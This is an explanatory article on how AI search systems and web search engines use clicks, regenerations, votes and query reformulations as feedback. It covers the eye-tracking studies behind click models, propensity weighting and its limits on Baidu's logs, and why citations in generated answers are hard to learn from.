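# How AI search systems learn from clicks, regenerations, votes and other user feedback

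## What an AI search system does and what it records about its users

In AI search, a language model writes an answer from documents the system has just retrieved, usually citing them. Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and Baidu's AI search all follow this pattern, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Users respond to an answer by opening a cited page, rewording the question, asking for another answer, pressing a thumbs-down button or leaving. Operators log these reactions, use them to compare versions of the system, and in some cases train parts of the system on them.

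How much an operator can learn from such a log depends on how the system produced the answer and how much of that process the user could see.

### One query, from question to answer

*NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works through the request "Plan a trip to attend SIGIR 2025". SIGIR is an academic conference on information retrieval, held that year in Padua, Italy.

**Query decomposition.** A language model splits the request into sub-queries: flights from the user's city, the conference's place and dates, hotels near the venue, and sightseeing nearby. Google calls its version query fan-out. In its example, a question about a weedy lawn leads to searches such as "best herbicides for lawns". The sub-queries for Padua leave out conference registration, and they look for flights before the dates are known. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes Baidu's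 system, in which a planning component arranges sub-tasks in a graph of dependencies so that a flight search can wait for the dates. At this step the log needs to include both the user's own words and the sub-queries, because the two differ. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced ChatGPT's web search between March and July 2026. The GPT-5.5 Instant setting issued 1.45 queries per answer on average, and in 1,600 runs it never searched for exactly what the user had typed. GPT-5.4 Thinking issued an average of 11.82, over about three rounds of searching.

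**Retrieval.** For each sub-query, the retriever fetches candidate documents, often short passages rather than whole pages. In a common design, neural networks turn the query and every passage into vectors, and the retriever returns the *k* passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the query's. For the sub-query about place and dates, Dai and colleagues imagine three results: a news article that mentions SIGIR in passing, the official announcement, and the proceedings of the 2023 conference. The log entry contains all the retrieved candidates, including any the system later discards.

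**Reranking.** Engineers tune the retriever for recall, so that the useful documents are somewhere in the pool, and the reranker for precision, so that the few documents it keeps are good ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) makes this distinction. A good reranker would put the official announcement above the news article and drop the old proceedings. The system logs the shortened list, in order. That list, the user's question and any instructions make up the context, which is the text the language model is given when it writes.

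**Answer writing.** The language model combines the selected passages into prose and attaches citations. The log holds the answer and the cited documents, and a careful operator also records the model version and its settings. GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main candidate pages per answer and cited between six and seven, counting supporting pages attached to a citation. When Jiang and colleagues ran each query 20 times on that model, 44.5% of the pages retrieved for a query appeared in only one run. An operator who stores only the question and the answer therefore can't recover the documents later by running the search again.

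**Display.** The interface shows the answer with its links and buttons, and the system logs what appeared where and what the user then did. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues released such a log with *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). It covers 258,935 queries and 432,059 interactions from February to August 2025 on Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. Asta has two tools, one that returns a ranked list of papers with short generated summaries and one that writes a report in sections with citations. The tables give each listed paper's position, the papers each report cites, and when users expanded a section or clicked through to a paper.

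Bai, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *DMA*, an account of a reranker trained on user feedback, write one turn of such a log as five items:

(query, retrieved pool, reranked list, answer, feedback)

The user usually sees the first and the fourth, plus whichever documents the answer cites.

### How a page of ten links differs

On a conventional results page, users did much of this work by hand. They split the problem into searches, chose among the results and put the findings together. This was laborious, but each step left a trace attached to one document. A click showed which result the user chose from the list, a long stay on the page suggested that it was useful, and a quick return suggested the opposite. As Dai and colleagues describe it, search companies trained their ranking models on these traces, better rankings drew more users, and more users left more traces. AI search breaks this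 loop because most of the feedback it collects is a like, a dislike or a short comment on the finished answer. The company can't tell from a dislike whether the system split up the problem badly, retrieved the wrong documents or wrote the answer poorly.

Clicks have also become rarer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its results, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without an overview, and ended their browsing session after 26% of visits, compared with 16%. The study is observational, and longer queries and questions are more likely to produce an overview, but the differences remained after controlling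 for those features of the query and for individual habits. A session counted as ended when the person left the browser for five seconds or more, so the measure doesn't distinguish people who found an answer from people who gave up.

*SearchLog* (2026), which presents a browser extension for recording searches in laboratory studies, points out that when people read and use a summary without opening any website, a log of queries, clicks and addresses misses most of what happened. The report of a July 2024 workshop of 44 researchers, *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Allan, Choi and colleagues, 2024), similarly says it is unclear what counts as meaningful feedback once clicks on documents are no longer available. The candidates it lists include reworded questions, the absence of a follow-up question, interactions with citations and eye tracking.

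### The signals, and what each one bears on

Bai and colleagues sort feedback by the part of the system it concerns. Document-level signals are about a single document, list-level signals are about the whole set of retrieved documents, and response-level signals are about the written answer.

Feedback also differs in whether the user meant it as an opinion. Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*, call feedback explicit when users state their view directly, as with a like or a rating, and implicit when someone has to infer it from their behaviour. The table below classes copying an answer and asking for a new one as implicit, response-level signals, because a person who presses the copy button, for example, has stated no opinion and has reacted to a text without necessarily seeing the list behind it. Bai and colleagues instead class both as explicit,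 list-level signals.

| Signal | Level | Kind | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on a result | Document | Implicit | The result looked relevant | It stood at the top, where people look first |
| Click on a citation | Document | Implicit | The user wants to read more | The user doubts the claim and is checking it |
| Dwell time | Document (time on a page) or response (time on the answer) | Implicit | The text is worth reading | The text is long or confusing |
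| Reformulated query | List or response | Implicit | The results missed the need | The results taught the user a better question |
| Copy | Response | Implicit | The answer is good enough to use | The user wants to check or repair it elsewhere |
| Regeneration | Response | Implicit | The answer was poor | The user wants a second version to compare |
| Vote | Response, or document where single sources have buttons | Explicit | The answer helped | The answer was pleasant or agreed with the user |
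| Follow-up message | Response | Explicit if it states a verdict, otherwise implicit | Something was missing or wrong | The answer was good enough to build on |
| Return visit | The whole system | Implicit | Earlier answers served the user well | The task is unfinished, or there is no alternative |

The readings in the last column are plausible. On Asta's report tool, the rate at which users opened the evidence behind a citation rose by 27% between their first query and their fourth, which Haddad and colleagues interpret as users learning to verify claims. On the paper-finding tool, clicks through to papers fell by 24% over the same span, which they explain by saying that the list already gave experienced users enough information. Many near-duplicate queries just made a small addition to the original, such as "respond in Chinese", so a repeat doesn't necessarily mean that the system found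 the wrong papers.

Reading time has a similar problem. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, a 2026 study of mouse and gaze signals, finds that people spend longer on the response they like. It also suggests that part of the mouse signal comes from scrolling, since people can read a short answer without moving the pointer. *Introducing ORKG ASK* (2025), which describes a scholarly search system, treats clicks on "Load more" as interest in further related work, but some of those users may have found nothing good on the first page.

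Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but there is little of it. Asta's users voted on fewer than 2% of reports. Some comments were requests for a revision, such as "Its very good but I need to add a historical component".

### Event, judgement and interest

A logged event, the user's judgement and the user's interest are easy to confuse. The *event* is what the log records, such as a user pressing a certain button at a certain time. The *judgement* is the opinion an analyst infers from the event, for instance that the user found the answer useful. The user's *interest* is what would actually serve them, whatever they thought when they pressed the button.

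A user can be satisfied with an answer that doesn't serve their interests, as the Padua trip shows. In the example from Dai and colleagues, the system's first answer puts the conference at the University of Padua from 15 July, but it actually opened on 13 July at the city's congress centre. If the user likes the tidy answer, copies it into a calendar and votes it up, the system can correctly infer satisfaction from the copy and the vote. The user will still arrive two days late at the wrong building. More data and better statistics can improve the inference from events to judgement, but they help much less with the inference from judgement to interest, because the user doesn't know about the mistake when voting.

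In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) formalise the problem for recommendations on Twitter. They treat the value of an item to a user as an unobserved variable *V*, for which clicks, replies and retweets are only evidence. The quantity to optimise is then P(*V* = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the item given everything the user did with it. This probability cannot be calculated from logs alone, because logs don't record *V*. The designer has to assume how *V* relates to at least one behaviour, which they call the anchor. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people almost never value a post on which they click it. Using that assumption, a model of how the behaviours depend on one another and some rough estimates from past data, their method ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and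 a reply as stronger than a click. Because the anchor is itself a user's verdict, the method estimates something like the user's considered judgement and would not detect a confident factual error.

Most operators settle the matter with a cruder rule, and the rules disagree. Haddad and colleagues use the share of reports with at least one click through to a paper as their main measure of success. Baidu's reward for training its answer writer, as Li and colleagues give it, is

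(likes − dislikes) / (page views + clicks)

computed after smoothing the counts. Whenever likes outnumber dislikes, an extra click *lowers* this reward. The clicks differ somewhat, since Baidu counts clicks on the answer and Asta counts clicks on a source, but in each case somebody had to decide what a click was worth.

Researchers often defend their choice of feedback signal by showing that it predicts another signal. Haddad and colleagues justify using click-through because it predicts whether users come back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which trains a chatbot on heart-emoji reactions, likewise asks that a signal correlate with retention or engagement, and concedes that the choice often begins with "vibes". These checks compare one recorded user behavior with another. On Asta, 62.3% of users returned after a report that a language model had rated good, and 54.7%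 returned after one it had rated poor, so return visits give some, but limited, information about quality.

### How feedback becomes training

Suppose the log of the Padua query contains two pieces of feedback. The user marked the official announcement as relevant and the 2023 proceedings as irrelevant. The user also saw two answers and preferred answer A, which gave the official dates, to answer B.

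The marks on documents can be used directly as supervised labels, with 1 for the announcement and 0 for the proceedings. The reranker assigns each document a probability *p* of being relevant, and the training penalty for a document labelled 1 is −ln *p*. If the reranker gives the announcement a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 1.20; at 0.8, it is 0.22. Training adjusts the reranker's parameters to reduce the total penalty over many such labels.

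The choice between answers yields no label of that sort, because it shows only that A was better than B. The usual tool is a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* and learns from recorded choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 for answer A predicts that users will choose it 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the logged choices. Only differences between scores matter, so no particular score marks an answer as acceptable. If both answers had given the wrong date, the reward model would still have learned to score one of them higher.

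The last step, policy optimisation, changes the system so that its outputs score well. The policy is the model under training, seen as a set of probabilities over possible outputs: answers for a writer, orderings for a reranker. Pushing the score as high as possible is risky, because the reward model has learned only from outputs like those that users compared, and its scores for very different ones may mean little. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and maximise

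average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this rule multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Say that the starting model writes answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and that A scores 2 points higher. With β = 4, the share of A rises to 29%. With β = 1 it reaches 65%, and with β = 0.5 it reaches 93%.

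The choice of starting policy matters in practice. Both Li and colleagues at Baidu and Bai and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that updates a model in limited steps, and measure the penalty against the previous version of the policy instead of the original one. This limits each update but not the total change, so a system that keeps learning from new feedback can end up far from where it began without ever receiving a large penalty.

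## Clicks on documents and how they are corrected for what users saw

Search engines were learning from clicks long before they wrote answers, and the standard methods for correcting biased feedback come from that work. The basic difficulty is that a log records which result a user clicked but not which others the user looked at, so a result without clicks may be useless or just unseen.

### What searchers look at before they click

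In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked searchers' eye movements and compared their clicks with other people's judgements of the same results. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) describes the experiments in full.

In the first phase, 34 Cornell students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The eye-tracker produced usable recordings for 29 of the students. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. They paid less attention to results further down, especially those they had to scroll to reach. They mostly read from the top down. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 82.6% of cases and at the fourth in 47.8%.

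The extra clicks on the first result could mean that Google had put the best result there. To test this, the researchers recruited 22 more students and obtained usable recordings from 16. They passed the students' searches through a server that secretly altered the results page. One group saw Google's order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. Judges who had not done the searches ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked.

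In the swapped condition, the judges preferred the second result on 36 pages. The students clicked only the first result on 10 of these and only the second on 7. On the 28 pages where the judges preferred the first result, the students clicked only the first on 15 and only the second on 1. Relevance clearly affected the clicks, but so did position, even though the students had looked at both results. The researchers called the effect of position *trust bias*, conjecturing that users trusted Google to have put the better result first. The counts are small, but the effect was statistically significant with both Google's own order and the swapped one.

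When the list was reversed, the students searched further down, and the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked on worse results, whose average rank from the judges went from 2.10 to 2.45 (1 is the best result on the page). A click therefore depends partly on the other results on the page, so a document could get a click on a poor page that it wouldn't get on a good one.

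### Reading a click as a comparison

For these reasons Joachims and colleagues proposed treating a click as a choice among the results the user had probably seen, rather than as a judgment that the document is relevant. Their main rule is that a clicked result is preferred to every unclicked result above it. If a user clicks results 1, 3 and 5, the rule infers that they preferred 3 to 2, 5 to 2, and 5 to 4. It infers nothing about results 6 and 7, which the user may never have reached. For the Padua trip, a click on the official announcement in second place would show that the user preferred it to the news article above it, but not whether they preferred it to the old proceedings below.

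In the first phase, these preferences agreed with the judges' 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Reordering the results made no significant difference to the rule's accuracy. Some other plausible rules did worse. Preferring a later click to an earlier one was right 67.2% of the time in the first phase and less than half the time in the reversed condition. Preferring a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it scored 84.1%, but that figure is inflated because Google's order was already good. The rule would have scored 62.4% even if users had blindly clicked the top result every time.

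The preferences don't need to be very accurate to be useful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) simulated 4,000 users and trained a ranking model on preferences derived from their clicks, using this rule and several related ones. The simulations varied how well users could judge a result from its snippet, so that between 5% and 48% of the preferences were wrong. The ranking improved at every noise level, though by less as the noise grew.

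A more serious flaw is that every preference the rule produces favours a lower result over a higher one, so a model trained on these preferences alone tends to reverse the existing ranking. Engineers have to add another constraint to preserve the order.

### The examination model

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, kept all the clicks and corrected each one for the chance that the user had seen the result. They began with a simple model of a click, in which a user clicks a result if, and only if, they examine it and find it relevant:

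P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant)

In the basic version, the chance that a user examines a result, called the click's propensity, depends only on the result's rank. Relevance depends only on the query and the document.

Suppose a search engine shows the same list 1,000 times. All users examine document A, at rank 1, and 30% find it relevant. Document B is at rank 3, where 40% of users examine it, and 60% of those users find it relevant.

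| | Rank | Propensity | Relevance | Expected clicks | Weight per click | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Document B | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 240 | 2.5 | 600 |

A looks better by raw clicks. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by its propensity, so a click on B counts for 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The extra weight stands in for users who would have clicked B had they looked that far. The weighted totals, 300 and 600, match the true relevance of the two documents over 1,000 displays. This holds in general because the expected value of a weighted click is (propensity × relevance) / propensity, and the propensity cancels, leaving the relevance.

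A ranking model can be trained directly on the weighted clicks. In the version Joachims and colleagues used, the loss for a proposed ranking is the sum, over all clicks, of the clicked document's new rank divided by its propensity. A lower loss is better. If only A and B are being ranked, the loss is 300 × 1 + 600 × 2 = 1,500 with A first and 600 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 1,200 with B first, so the model learns to put B first. Without the weights, the losses are 780 and 840, and the model learns to keep A first.

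The method has two practical advantages. Results without clicks add nothing to the sum, so nobody has to decide whether the user rejected or missed them. And because the method corrects each click separately, it works even when nobody repeats a query. Earlier click models estimated a document's relevance to a query from many users who had typed the same query, so they were of little help with rare queries or searches of a person's own email.

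Users also click on irrelevant results by mistake. If users who examine a result make this mistake at the same rate at every rank, the totals are wrong, but the best ranking still scores highest, given enough data.

### Rarely seen results and the price of correcting them

The correction is right on average, but the total from any single log can be far off when propensities are small. Document B's expected total is 600 with a standard deviation of about 34, so most logs of 1,000 displays would give a total close to 600. If B were ranked so low that only 2% of users examined it, it would get about 12 clicks, each counted as 50. The expected total would still be 600, but the standard deviation would be about 172.

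Engineers usually respond by *clipping*, which treats any propensity below some threshold as equal to the threshold. This makes the estimate more stable but restores part of the bias. With a threshold of 0.1, each of the 12 clicks counts for 10. The standard deviation falls back to about 34, but the expected total falls to 120, which puts the better document behind A again.

In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a model trained on uncorrected clicks beat one trained on weighted clicks when the log was small. As the log grew, the uncorrected model hardly improved, because more data doesn't remove bias, while the weighted model approached the performance of one trained on complete human ratings. Overestimating small propensities did little harm to the weighted model, but underestimating them could harm it.

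### Where the propensities come from

No log contains the propensities, so they have to be estimated. The most direct way is to show the same document at different ranks. If the engine shows document A at rank 3 for another 1,000 displays, the model predicts 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 120 clicks, compared with 300 at rank 1. Because the document hasn't changed, the ratio of 120 to 300, or 0.4, must be the chance that users examine rank 3 relative to rank 1. These ratios are enough, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the rankings.

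Joachims and colleagues estimated propensities on a live search engine for scientific articles by swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21 for seven days. The smallest propensity they found was about 0.12. They then trained one model on weighted clicks and another on raw clicks, using 21 days of logs with about 7,200 clicks. To compare the models, they merged both sets of results into a single list for real users. The weighted model's results got more clicks on 95 queries, fewer on 60 and the same number on 102. In the same kind of comparison with the engine's hand-tuned ranking, the weighted model got more clicks on 87 queries and fewer on 48, with 83 ties. The test was small and the engine was specialised, but both training and evaluation used real clicks.

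Swapping results briefly makes the list worse for some users. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by learning propensities and relevance from the same log. Its dual learning algorithm trains a ranking model on clicks weighted by the estimated chance of examination, and an examination model on clicks weighted by the estimated relevance, using each model's estimates to train the other. This only works if documents have appeared at different ranks. If B has always been at rank 3, its 240 clicks fit a propensity of 0.4 and a relevance of 0.6 just as well as 0.8 and 0.3.

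### Why trust in the top result breaks the model

The examination model assumes that position affects only whether users see a result. In the eye-tracking study, position also affected which results users clicked among those they had seen. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) proves that in general no choice of weights can correct for this second effect.

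A made-up example shows why. Users examine both of the top two results every time and click every relevant one. They also click 40% of irrelevant results at rank 1, because they trust the engine, but only 10% at rank 2. Two equally relevant documents are each shown 1,000 times, one at rank 1 and the other at rank 2.

| Relevance of both documents | Clicks at rank 1 | Clicks at rank 2 | Weight rank 2 needs |
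|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 550 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Each row calls for a different weight, and choosing the right one requires knowing the relevance, which is what the engine is trying to find out. Position bias removes clicks, and a multiplier can restore them. Trust bias *adds* clicks, which have to be subtracted. With trust bias the chance of a click has the form

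P(click) = α × P(relevant) + β

where β is the chance that a user clicks an irrelevant result at that rank, and α is how much more often they click a relevant one. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore replace each click value, 1 or 0, by (click − β) / α. In the middle row of the table, rank 1 has α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which gives (700 − 400) / 0.6 = 500. Rank 2 has α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, which gives (550 − 100) / 0.9 = 500, so the two documents come out equal, as they should. One consequence is that a result displayed without being clicked now counts slightly against the document. When β is zero, the formula turns back into ordinary propensity weighting.

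The proof is sound, but imperfect corrections may still be useful. An earlier method, which gives less weight to clicks at ranks where users are too trusting, is imperfect by the same proof, yet its inventors reported significant improvements in searches of email and other personal documents. The evidence for the subtraction method comes from clicks simulated with the trust model it assumes, so it shows only that the method works when that model is true.

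### Dwell time as a filter

A click mostly reflects the title and snippet, since that is all the user has seen at the time. Some clicks therefore go to pages with promising snippets but disappointing contents. In the second phase of the eye-tracking study, preferences from the main rule agreed 83.1% of the time with judges who had read the snippets and 78.2% of the time with judges who had read the pages.

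Dwell time, the time between the click and the user's return, can catch some of these. For example, an engine might discard any click followed by a return within 30 seconds and weight the rest. If 60 of document B's 240 clicks ended in quick returns, the remaining 180 would give a weighted total of 450 instead of 600. This filter can supplement propensity weighting but can't replace it, because it only removes clicks and can't add any for users who never saw the document.

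Whether reading time is informative depends on the task. Joachims and colleagues review earlier studies in which it indicated interest in news stories. They also review one by Kelly and Belkin in which it varied too much between people and tasks to indicate whether search results were relevant. Someone who opens the official SIGIR announcement to find the opening date may need only five seconds, and a filter that drops visits shorter than 30 seconds would discard that useful click. Fox and colleagues had more success by combining reading time with other behaviour, such as how the user left the results page.

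### What happened on Baidu's logs

Most research on click correction uses simulated clicks because few academics have access to a search engine. Researchers usually take documents that experts have rated, simulate clicks with an examination model (a model of which results users look at), and test whether a correction recovers the ratings from those clicks. This test favors corrections that assume the same examination model.

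Baidu released an alternative in 2022, a log of 1.2 billion search sessions from its Chinese search engine, along with expert ratings of 397,572 query-document pairs. In the first experiments on it, by Zou and colleagues, four standard corrections did no better overall than a model trained on raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) questioned this result in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. They found that a random ordering of the test documents scored higher than every model in the original comparison. One of the corrections used propensities copied from a software library instead of estimates from Baidu's logs, and about a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful content.

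They repaired these faults, trained on about 1.8 million sessions, and tested on 6,985 queries for which experts had rated documents from 0 to 4. They estimated the propensities by comparing clicks on documents that had appeared at several ranks for the same query. A separate method based on similar documents gave nearly the same estimates. Baidu's users had a strong bias towards the top of the page, so the clicks needed considerable correction.

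The table compares models trained on raw clicks with models trained on propensity-weighted clicks. The score is discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results, which is higher when highly rated documents are near the top. The rerankers are small networks that take a language model's fixed representation of the query and document as input. For the other rows, Hager and colleagues trained the language model itself on clicks. Each type of model learned either from one document at a time or from the whole list at once.

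| Model and training | Raw clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker, one document at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Reranker, whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model, one document at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, whole list | 8.48 | 7.45 |

Random ordering scored 6.69. Weighting made little difference to the rerankers and made the language models clearly worse. Other corrections did somewhat better, including one that raised the one-document language model from 7.25 to 7.46, but none improved the rankings consistently. The training objective affected the rerankers much more than the corrections did. Their uncorrected scores ranged from 7.55 to 8.23 depending on the objective.

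BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by the words they share with the query, reached 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks. When the researchers gave the BM25 score to a reranker as one of its inputs and trained it on clicks, the best result was only 7.81, because the training had taught the model to use that score poorly.

As designed, every correction that could be tested on click prediction predicted users' clicks better than the uncorrected model did. But this didn't lead to rankings that the experts preferred.

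Hager and colleagues discuss several explanations. One plausible explanation is a mismatch between training and testing. The models learned from the ten results that Baidu had shown, while the experts rated documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, many of which were presumably much worse. A model that has only compared good documents may be bad at rejecting poor ones, whereas counting the words that a query and document share does this quite well. Users and experts may also want different things. An expert rates how well a document matches a query, but a user may be halfway through a task and looking for something specific. The researchers' propensity estimates make it unlikely that there was no position bias, or that the logs were too uniform to reveal it.

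These results are compatible with the live test on the scientific search engine, where the weighted model won, because that test measured success by users' clicks and the Baidu study measured it by experts' ratings. Propensity weighting estimates what users would have clicked if they had examined every result. A more accurate correction won't remove differences between those clicks and what experts consider relevant.

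### Attempts since then

Work since the Baidu reanalysis has mostly tried to describe users more realistically. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) lets the propensity vary from query to query. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Yan and Wen (2025) object that earlier corrections assume an "average" user, and estimate propensities that account for differences in how people search and browse. They tested the method on two partly simulated datasets and one real one. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) criticises combining every kind of bias into a single number, which makes it hard to correct for position and trust together. Vardasbi and colleagues had already proved something close to this. The paper proposes training the ranking scores to be independent of each source of bias.

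*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) applies a technique from econometrics and tests it on several datasets, including Baidu's. It describes Baidu's expert ratings as unbiased ground truth. Hager and colleagues had questioned that view, at least when the aim is to satisfy users. The query-level study also tests against Baidu's expert ratings, and it trains only on sessions with at least one click in the top ten. In the sample that Hager and colleagues analysed, more than half of the sessions had no clicks.

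More detailed user models could help if the simple examination model was too crude. But clicks and expert ratings may measure different things however detailed the model is, and a higher score against the ratings wouldn't show which of the two a search engine should follow.

Real logs also remain scarce. In *Embedding Surgery*, Amendola, Mallia and Perego (2026) propose correcting a retriever by slightly moving the vectors of individual documents. Because they lacked real query logs, they tested the method on simulated clicks, where the chance that a user examines a result falls as a fixed power of its rank.

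### Click data at Google

Google has the largest collection of search clicks, and some of its uses became public in *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over the company's search business. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president responsible for search quality, testified in 2023 about Navboost, a ranking system that used 13 months of data on which results people clicked for a given query. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. His opinion treated this data as a major advantage, since Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. A Google engineer told colleagues in a 2016 internal presentation, which became evidence in the case, that the company hardly looked at documents and judged them mainly by how people reacted to them.

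This kind of memory works well for popular queries, where the engine has recorded thousands of people's choices from similar lists. It helps less with queries nobody has typed before, where weighting individual clicks and training a general model should help most.

In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share parts of its search index and some user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data-sharing requirement during the appeal. A competitor that received the data would still have to correct it for where Google had displayed each result.

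### Documents that only the model reads

These corrections also apply to AI search where users still choose from a ranked list, as in Asta's paper-finding tool, but they don't apply in the same way to written answers. Bai and colleagues also weight clicks by exposure in their reranker, DMA.

GPT-5.5 Instant retrieves about 23 pages for an answer and leaves about 16 uncited, so the user has no chance to examine those 16. Their propensity is therefore zero, but propensity weighting requires it to be above zero for every relevant document. Clipping doesn't help, because a document with no clicks has a total of zero whatever the weight. Vardasbi and colleagues note that nothing can be learned at ranks that users never see. If the model took the correct dates for the Padua conference from a page but didn't cite it, that page would look the same in the click log as one the model didn't use.

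The chapter on generative retrieval by Ai and colleagues extends the word "user" to language-model agents and counts their interactions with the system as feedback. By that definition, a citation would be a kind of click by the model, though it shows what was convenient for the model to quote, which isn't the same as what helped the person who asked.

Clicks on citations are harder to correct for what users saw than clicks in a list of results. In a list, the chance that a user looks at a result depends mainly on its rank, and engineers can measure this effect by swapping two results. A citation sits next to the claim it supports, so whether a reader notices it depends on how far they read, how visible the link is and how much the claim interests them. Engineers can reorder a list of sources at the foot of an answer, but they can't move a citation to another sentence without making the answer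 wrong.

The model also assumes that people click the relevant documents they see, so it would still be wrong even if we knew exactly what users examined. In AI search, a relevant document may go unclicked because the answer already used it. If the answer correctly gives the conference dates from the official announcement, the user doesn't need to open the announcement. A vaguer source that leaves the user uncertain may get more clicks. People rarely click cited sources, so a few clicks like these can make up much of the data.

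Suppose an answer gives 15 July as the opening date of a conference, and the user clicks the citation beside it. The user may be interested in the conference and want to read about the programme. They may doubt the date because a colleague mentioned the 13th. Or they may check every date before booking a flight. Interest is a reason to rank the page higher, while doubt is a reason to look for an error in the answer or the page. A routine check is little evidence for either until the user has read the page. Dwell time doesn't distinguish the three motives, because someone who finds the right date at once leaves quickly and someone who finds a contradiction may stay to read on. A reranker that counts every click in the page's favour would promote the page in all three cases, even if its date is wrong.

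## Reformulated queries, missing clicks and comparisons of whole result lists

When someone looks over a page of search results, clicks nothing and types a different query, the results as a whole probably didn't help. If they click nothing and leave, they may have given up, or they may have found what they wanted on the page itself. Both reactions are to the whole set of results rather than to any one document, and both matter more in AI search because people rarely click on documents there.

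### Learning about one query from the next

A user of the Cornell University library's website searched for "NDLF", looking for the National Digital Library Foundation, and got only staff meeting notes. The right page probably didn't contain the abbreviation, so the search engine didn't retrieve it, and clicks on the results couldn't promote it. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) addressed this problem by learning from query chains, which are series of queries with one aim. If a user rewords the query and then clicks the right page, the log connects that page with the first query as well.

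Their method infers that the user would have preferred the page they clicked after the second query to the results they passed over after the first. If the user clicked something after the first query, the passed-over results are the unclicked ones down to one place below the last click, because eye-tracking had shown that people usually look one result further. If the user clicked nothing, the passed-over results are the top two. Suppose someone searches for "SIGIR Padua", sees a news article and the 2023 proceedings at the top, and clicks nothing. They then search for "SIGIR 2025 official site" and click the announcement. The ranking model learns to place the announcement above the other two pages for "SIGIR Padua".

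Radlinski and Joachims checked these preferences against five judges' rankings of the pages that 16 students had come across. When students had not clicked any result for the first query, the preferences were right 84.5% of the time, close to the 86.4% rate at which judges agreed with each other. When students had clicked a result, the preferences were right 68.0% of the time. Applying the top-two rule to chains with an earlier click gave 67.7%, so the missing click seems to explain the higher accuracy. With so few students, each figure is uncertain by six to nine percentage points.

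Chains also supplied more training data. About 9,900 queries and 7,400 clicks yielded 45,610 preferences without the rules that compare results across queries, and 120,134 with them. The researchers found the chains by grouping queries that came from the same IP address within half an hour, which was right about nine times in ten.

An AI search system searches with sub-queries it writes itself. An engineer can attach a user's preference to their question, but to train the retriever on a sub-query, the engineer has to guess which sub-query went wrong.

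### Telling a failed query from further exploration

In *Beyond Clicks*, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013) tested how well a reworded query predicts dissatisfaction. They sampled about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine. Annotators retraced each session and judged whether the first query had satisfied the user.

| The first query counts as satisfied if | Accuracy |
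|---|---|
| It received a click | 38.9% |
| It received a click with a visit of over 30 seconds | 56.1% |
| The next query was not a rewording | 79.2% |
| A classifier using clicks and the next query predicts it | 84.2% |

The published error rates imply that roughly four in ten of these queries had satisfied the user, so always guessing "dissatisfied" would have been right about 60% of the time, more often than either of the first two rules.

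The comparison favours rewording in two ways. Every query in the sample was followed by another, compared with only two-thirds of queries in the engine's logs, so the sample left out people who read an answer and stopped. The annotators could also see the next query while judging the first, so they may have relied on the same clue as the classifier. When the rule predicted dissatisfaction, it was right 97.6% of the time, but it still missed nearly a third of the queries that left people dissatisfied, because some people give up or change the subject instead of rewording.

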